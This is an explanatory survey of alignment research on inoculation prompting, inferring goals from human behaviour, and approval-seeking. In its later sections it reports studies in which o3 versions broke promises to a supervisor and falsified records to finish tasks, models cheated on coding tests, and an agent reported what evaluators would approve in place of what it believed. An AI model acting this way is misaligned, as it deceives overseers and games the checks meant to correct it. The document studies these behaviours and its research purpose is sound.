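Tan and colleagues used inoculation prompting against *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly more generally. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may also express hostility to humans. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced this broader effect, although the model still learned to write insecure code.

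It even helped with a dataset that had also caused some misalignment, though it contained odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. But the instruction had to describe the unwanted behaviour. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, while a similar one that only mentioned writing code didn't.

By 2026, researchers had found several limits to the method. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is unreliable if the instruction can't produce the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses an instruction to write hate speech will still assign a low probability to examples of it, so it will learn from them. The instruction can also suppress habits that the developer wants to keep. During reinforcement learning, it can make the model produce the unwanted behaviour more often.

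Riché and colleagues found that the unwanted behaviour could also return when prompts shared keywords with the training instruction or had a similar structure, and even when they said the opposite. The model had learned from the instruction that the behaviour belonged to a particular context, but the instruction left the limits of that context unclear.

Their alternative is to train a small add-on that makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour, attach it while the model learns its main task, and then remove it. This worked even when no instruction could produce the behaviour, and with the basic version, fewer prompts could bring the behaviour back. Across nine tests, the add-ons on average struck a better balance between keeping good habits and suppressing bad ones, but the results varied too much to show how large the advantage was.

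In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) combined inoculation with midtraining. They invented a label that initially meant nothing to the model, then taught the model its meaning through documents in which AIs give dangerous advice when the label is present and behave well otherwise. In one document, an AI tells someone with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen. A researcher then explains in a note that without the label, the AI would have told them to get emergency help.

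The team then trained a 120-billion-parameter model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the label attached. Some versions of the data gave the advice in German or in the style of Shakespeare. When they tested the model without the label, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same label but without the documents. Its rate of other misbehaviour was 17%, compared with 41%. It still picked up the harmless styles to some extent.

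The documents had therefore given the label a meaning that changed what the model learned from later examples. But O'Brien and colleagues didn't get reliable results with either a smaller or a larger model from the same family. Prompts that resembled the training prompts could bring back bad behaviour even when the label was absent. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needed no special documents, reduced risky advice further and preserved more of the harmless styles.

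## What stays ambiguous when all three signals agree?

Even when a user's instructions, demonstrations and corrections all point to the same behaviour, the robot's goal can remain ambiguous. Teaching in more varied situations removes some of the ambiguity. But some rival goals would lead her to give the same three signals wherever she teaches, so more teaching of the same kind provides no evidence against them.

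### Is it what she wants, or a mistake?

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that she underestimated the work. An AI system that attributes her behaviour to a taste for short-term pleasure could conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so she can write it again.

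Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They model a person as a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes all her skills, habits and biases. Her behaviour is p(R). They then ask whether a learner that already knows what she would do in every possible situation can work out R.

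It can't, because every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and simply outputs whatever she does. For a user who carries her mug around a laptop, these explanations all predict her behaviour perfectly:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| The mug away from the laptop | Chooses well, apart from some slips |
| Nothing | Moves this way whatever she wants |
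| To make exactly the movements she makes | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid making exactly those movements | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The mug close to the laptop | Acts as if she wanted the opposite |

Her words and pushes are behaviour too, so the last explanation also accounts for her saying "Keep the mug away from the laptop". It describes someone who speaks against her own interests as well as acting against them. Watching her in a second environment can resolve some ambiguities that demonstrations leave, but not this one, because each explanation already accounts for what she would do in every environment.

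A learner can't rule out the absurd explanations by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. The second, third and fourth explanations need only a program that reproduces her behaviour, plus a few short lines. No explanation can be much shorter, since any correct explanation also reproduces her behaviour. The last explanation is the true one with two minus signs added, so simplicity can't distinguish her real goal from its exact opposite.

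Simplicity favours the absurd explanations only if the true one is noticeably longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove. They point out that a full account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But human behaviour is complicated, and the true explanation, though long, could still be the shortest one that produces it. If so, it would roughly tie with the absurd ones, and the learner would still have to guess. The reversed goal would tie with the real one either way.

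Their poker example is less artificial. Alice holds a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he has two particular cards. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win, because his manner has convinced her that he has the winning cards. Both goals lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

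### How far do modest assumptions go?

People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones will be enough.

Shah and colleagues tested this with 12 kinds of simulated people moving around grids. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network had to learn how each person planned and what she wanted. The researchers then calculated how much of the available reward someone could collect by planning perfectly for the inferred goal.

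| What the learner assumed | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| She plans perfectly | 67% |
| She chooses by the exponential rule | 80% |
| She plans the same way in similar tasks | 3% |
| The same, and she is close to optimal | 86% |
| The same, and her goals in some tasks are known | 90% |

The 3% is what one would expect from the impossibility result. Adding the assumption that people are roughly competent raised it to 86%, because someone who does the opposite of what she wants is extremely incompetent. This is good evidence that a modest assumption can rule out the absurd goals. But when the simulated person planned perfectly, the neural network, which had to learn the person's biases, achieved about 87%, compared with 98% for a learner that used an exact planning formula.

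Knowing some goals in advance also helps in other settings. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that learns how people behave from cases where their goals are known, then uses this to infer unknown goals. Economists have a similar problem, since the same choices can reflect different preferences or different beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a study of tennis players as an example. If researchers assume that a server wants to win, they can infer her beliefs from how she serves.

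These assumptions about people will never be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can lead to a huge error in the inferred goal. However, the proof depends on altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner saw, which is unlikely to happen naturally.

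They also prove a more hopeful result under an extra condition, which is roughly that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. The squared error in the inferred goal is then, on average, at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They checked this with demonstrations from ten people landing a simulated spacecraft, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of where these people were trying to land steadily improved as its model came closer to how they flew. However, the proofs assume that the right model of a person would identify a single goal, so they don't cover ambiguities that remain even with the right model.

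A known bias can even help a learner infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with rewards beyond it. If she is rational, she backs away whichever reward she prefers, so the learner can't infer her preference from her behaviour, but if she is over-optimistic, she heads for the reward she likes more. A learner that doesn't know she is over-optimistic may conclude that she doesn't mind the hole.

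Modest assumptions therefore seem to be enough for tasks that people do fairly well. They are less reliable when people consistently make the same mistake, because a learner that assumes near-optimal behaviour may interpret the mistake as a preference. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) gives an example involving confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. A biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another environment with rescaled rewards. The paper proposes that a system should intervene to tell the two cases apart, because observation alone cannot distinguish them.

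### The goal or the teacher's approval?

The user is present whenever she guides or pushes the arm, so a robot that keeps the mug away from the laptop and a robot that does whatever she would approve of will behave the same way in every lesson. They may behave differently once she leaves the room, or when she can't see the laptop from her chair.

Friedl and colleagues' lemma on ambiguous training applies here, with approval as the rival goal. An agent that always seeks approval does as well in training as one that pursues the intended goal, so a method that could return any optimal agent could return the approval-seeking one.

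They also prove two results about evaluators, the people or programs that score an agent's answers. If an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting what it believes. If the agent can learn to predict mistakes the evaluator makes during training, those mistakes remove the ambiguity but select the wrong goal. Every fully capable agent will then predict the verdict, because only an agent that reproduces the mistakes gets the best score.

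A variation on one of their examples shows the difference. Suppose an agent answers questions about the weather, and its evaluators read the same station report that it does. The wind gauge jams at zero, and only the agent can work this out from the other measurements. An honest agent would report that it is probably windy, while an agent that predicts its evaluators' judgments would report no wind.

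These results assume that the training method evaluates only behaviour and does not favour some equally successful agents over others. They also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much the approval of a *grader* influences language models. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. The researchers reasoned that if this approval influences a model, changing the model's beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour.

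They trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences are swapped. The documents describe each party's preferences but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

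The design needs the two parties to conflict. In early trials that described only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference directly in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised this as a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool. This is how often it broke the promise:

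| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often after learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty as it had before seeing any documents, but learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. A second test, about falsifying records, showed the same pattern. In 14 sets of coding tasks about style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the late version also sided with the grader more than the early version did. Its choices between other parties, such as users and European law, changed much less.

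The method also gave plausible results for models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. For one of these, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reversing the grader's preference for a coding style changed how often the model used that style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The evidence that approval-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. In the researchers' checks, a model they had trained to please users still appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training to please users had only a weak effect. Neither explanation accounts for why the late version of o3 responded much more strongly than the early one to the same documents.

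More varied training may not fix this. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels was enough to separate "get the coin" from "go right". But every new training task comes with a grader, so a model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict will succeed on those tasks too.

We could also get evidence by looking inside the system. If we could read the procedure that Alice follows at the poker table, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. This works only if we know what each part of the procedure represents. Højmark and colleagues cite early evidence from Anthropic, which found that the language model Claude Fable 5 had internal representations related to grading, and that suppressing them changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

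### When a new device appears

The earlier calculation with six goals couldn't separate "avoid the laptop" from "avoid all electronics" without a second device on the table, such as a phone. But the user can't add every device the robot will meet, and some don't exist yet.

Even the instruction "Keep drinks away from anything electronic" leaves unclear cases. The robot might come across a waterproof watch, a battery-powered candle or a passport with a chip in it. If she was thinking of what a spill would ruin, the instruction covers the passport but not the watch. She may never have thought about either, in which case she had no exact category in mind for the robot to discover.

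More lessons with the same laptop could even make the robot wrongly confident that only laptops matter. Similarly, a child who assumes that the corrections they receive are representative may learn too narrow a rule.

### Asking

A robot that keeps track of the goals it hasn't ruled out can take that uncertainty into account when it acts. This won't help with a system that has already learned to seek approval, because in that case its developers are the ones who are uncertain about its goal.

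Suppose a phone is on the table, and the robot can carry the mug over it or go around. Going around costs the user 2 points in delay. If she cares about all electronics, carrying the mug over the phone costs her 10. If she cares only about the laptop, it costs nothing. A question costs her half a point of attention. Compared with the best action for each goal, she loses:

| What the robot does | She cares only about the laptop | She cares about all electronics |
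|---|---|---|
| Carries the mug over the phone | 0 | 8 |
| Goes around | 2 | 0 |
| Asks, then acts on her answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the two goals are equally likely, asking is best on average. It remains best as long as the probability that she cares about all electronics is between about 6% and 75%. Outside that range, the robot should act on its best guess.

The main drawback of asking is that each question takes some of her attention, which adds up if the robot asks about every object in the house. Her answer may also be hasty, and it can't settle whether she wants something or is making a mistake, because the answer is itself behaviour that could reflect either one.

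The robot also has to notice that it needs to ask, and to find the right question. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang tested whether language models could find the right question by giving them problems that each lacked one fact, along with a list of questions to choose from. The best models did well on school mathematics, but they chose the right question only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues found that coding agents struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, but performed considerably better when they asked for the missing details. Models have improved a lot since then, so these results are only weak evidence about current ones.

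### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A robot can also avoid taking its stated goal literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues consider a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that looks for gold. She thinks about grass and dirt but not lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise lava. A robot that took this function literally would treat lava as harmless.

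Their robot instead treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, in the light of the environments she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true reward earned in those environments)

The reward in the exponent is what the robot would earn under the true reward function if it followed the written one. A possible true goal is therefore likely if the written reward function would have led to good behaviour where the designer expected the robot to work. Those environments contained no lava, so the true value of lava does not affect the formula. The robot remains uncertain about lava and will avoid it if it plans cautiously.

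Similarly, a robot whose instructions were written for tables without phones would learn nothing from them about phones. It would go around the phone and lose 2 points if the user doesn't care about the phone.

This caution applies to anything new, including things the user would like, so the robot might refuse to use a new serving trolley. The robot also has to know which environments the designer was thinking of. If it wrongly believes she had considered phones, it will read their absence from her instructions as permission. The calculation is also difficult, because the robot has to consider all the other reward functions she could have written.

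### Acting acceptably under every remaining goal

If the robot can't ask and has no reliable probabilities, it can choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop this approach for the feasible set. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary goal from the set and act as if it were the true one, with no estimate of how much this could cost. Their rule is to choose

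x = the option that minimises the largest loss L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set,

where L(r, x) is what the user would lose from option x if r were her real goal. If the robot can't ask about the phone, its largest possible loss is 8 if it carries the mug over the phone and 2 if it goes around, so it goes around. The rule also tells the user in advance that she will lose at most 2 points. Lazzati and Metelli call this number the *uninformativeness* of her signals for the task.

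The rule can also choose a reward function, and the safest one may lie outside the feasible set. If one candidate gives the phone no weight and the other weights it the same as the laptop, the best compromise may be to weight it half as much as the laptop, although neither candidate does.

This guarantee may still permit too large a loss. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the robot then needs more feedback, or its users have to accept a weaker guarantee. The rule can also give too much influence to an unlikely goal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the user is in a great hurry and doesn't care about the phone, so that going around would lose her 20 points. The largest possible loss from going around is now 20, so the robot will carry the mug over the phone. If the other two goals are equally likely, carrying it over the phone loses her about 4 points on average, compared with 1.2 for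 going around.

The rule also depends on what the designer assumes about the user's mistakes. If the user could be making any mistake, every reward function is in the feasible set. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot then does, its loss under some reward function in that set is at least half the worst possible loss. Caution can therefore protect the user only if the robot has some assumption about how people make mistakes.
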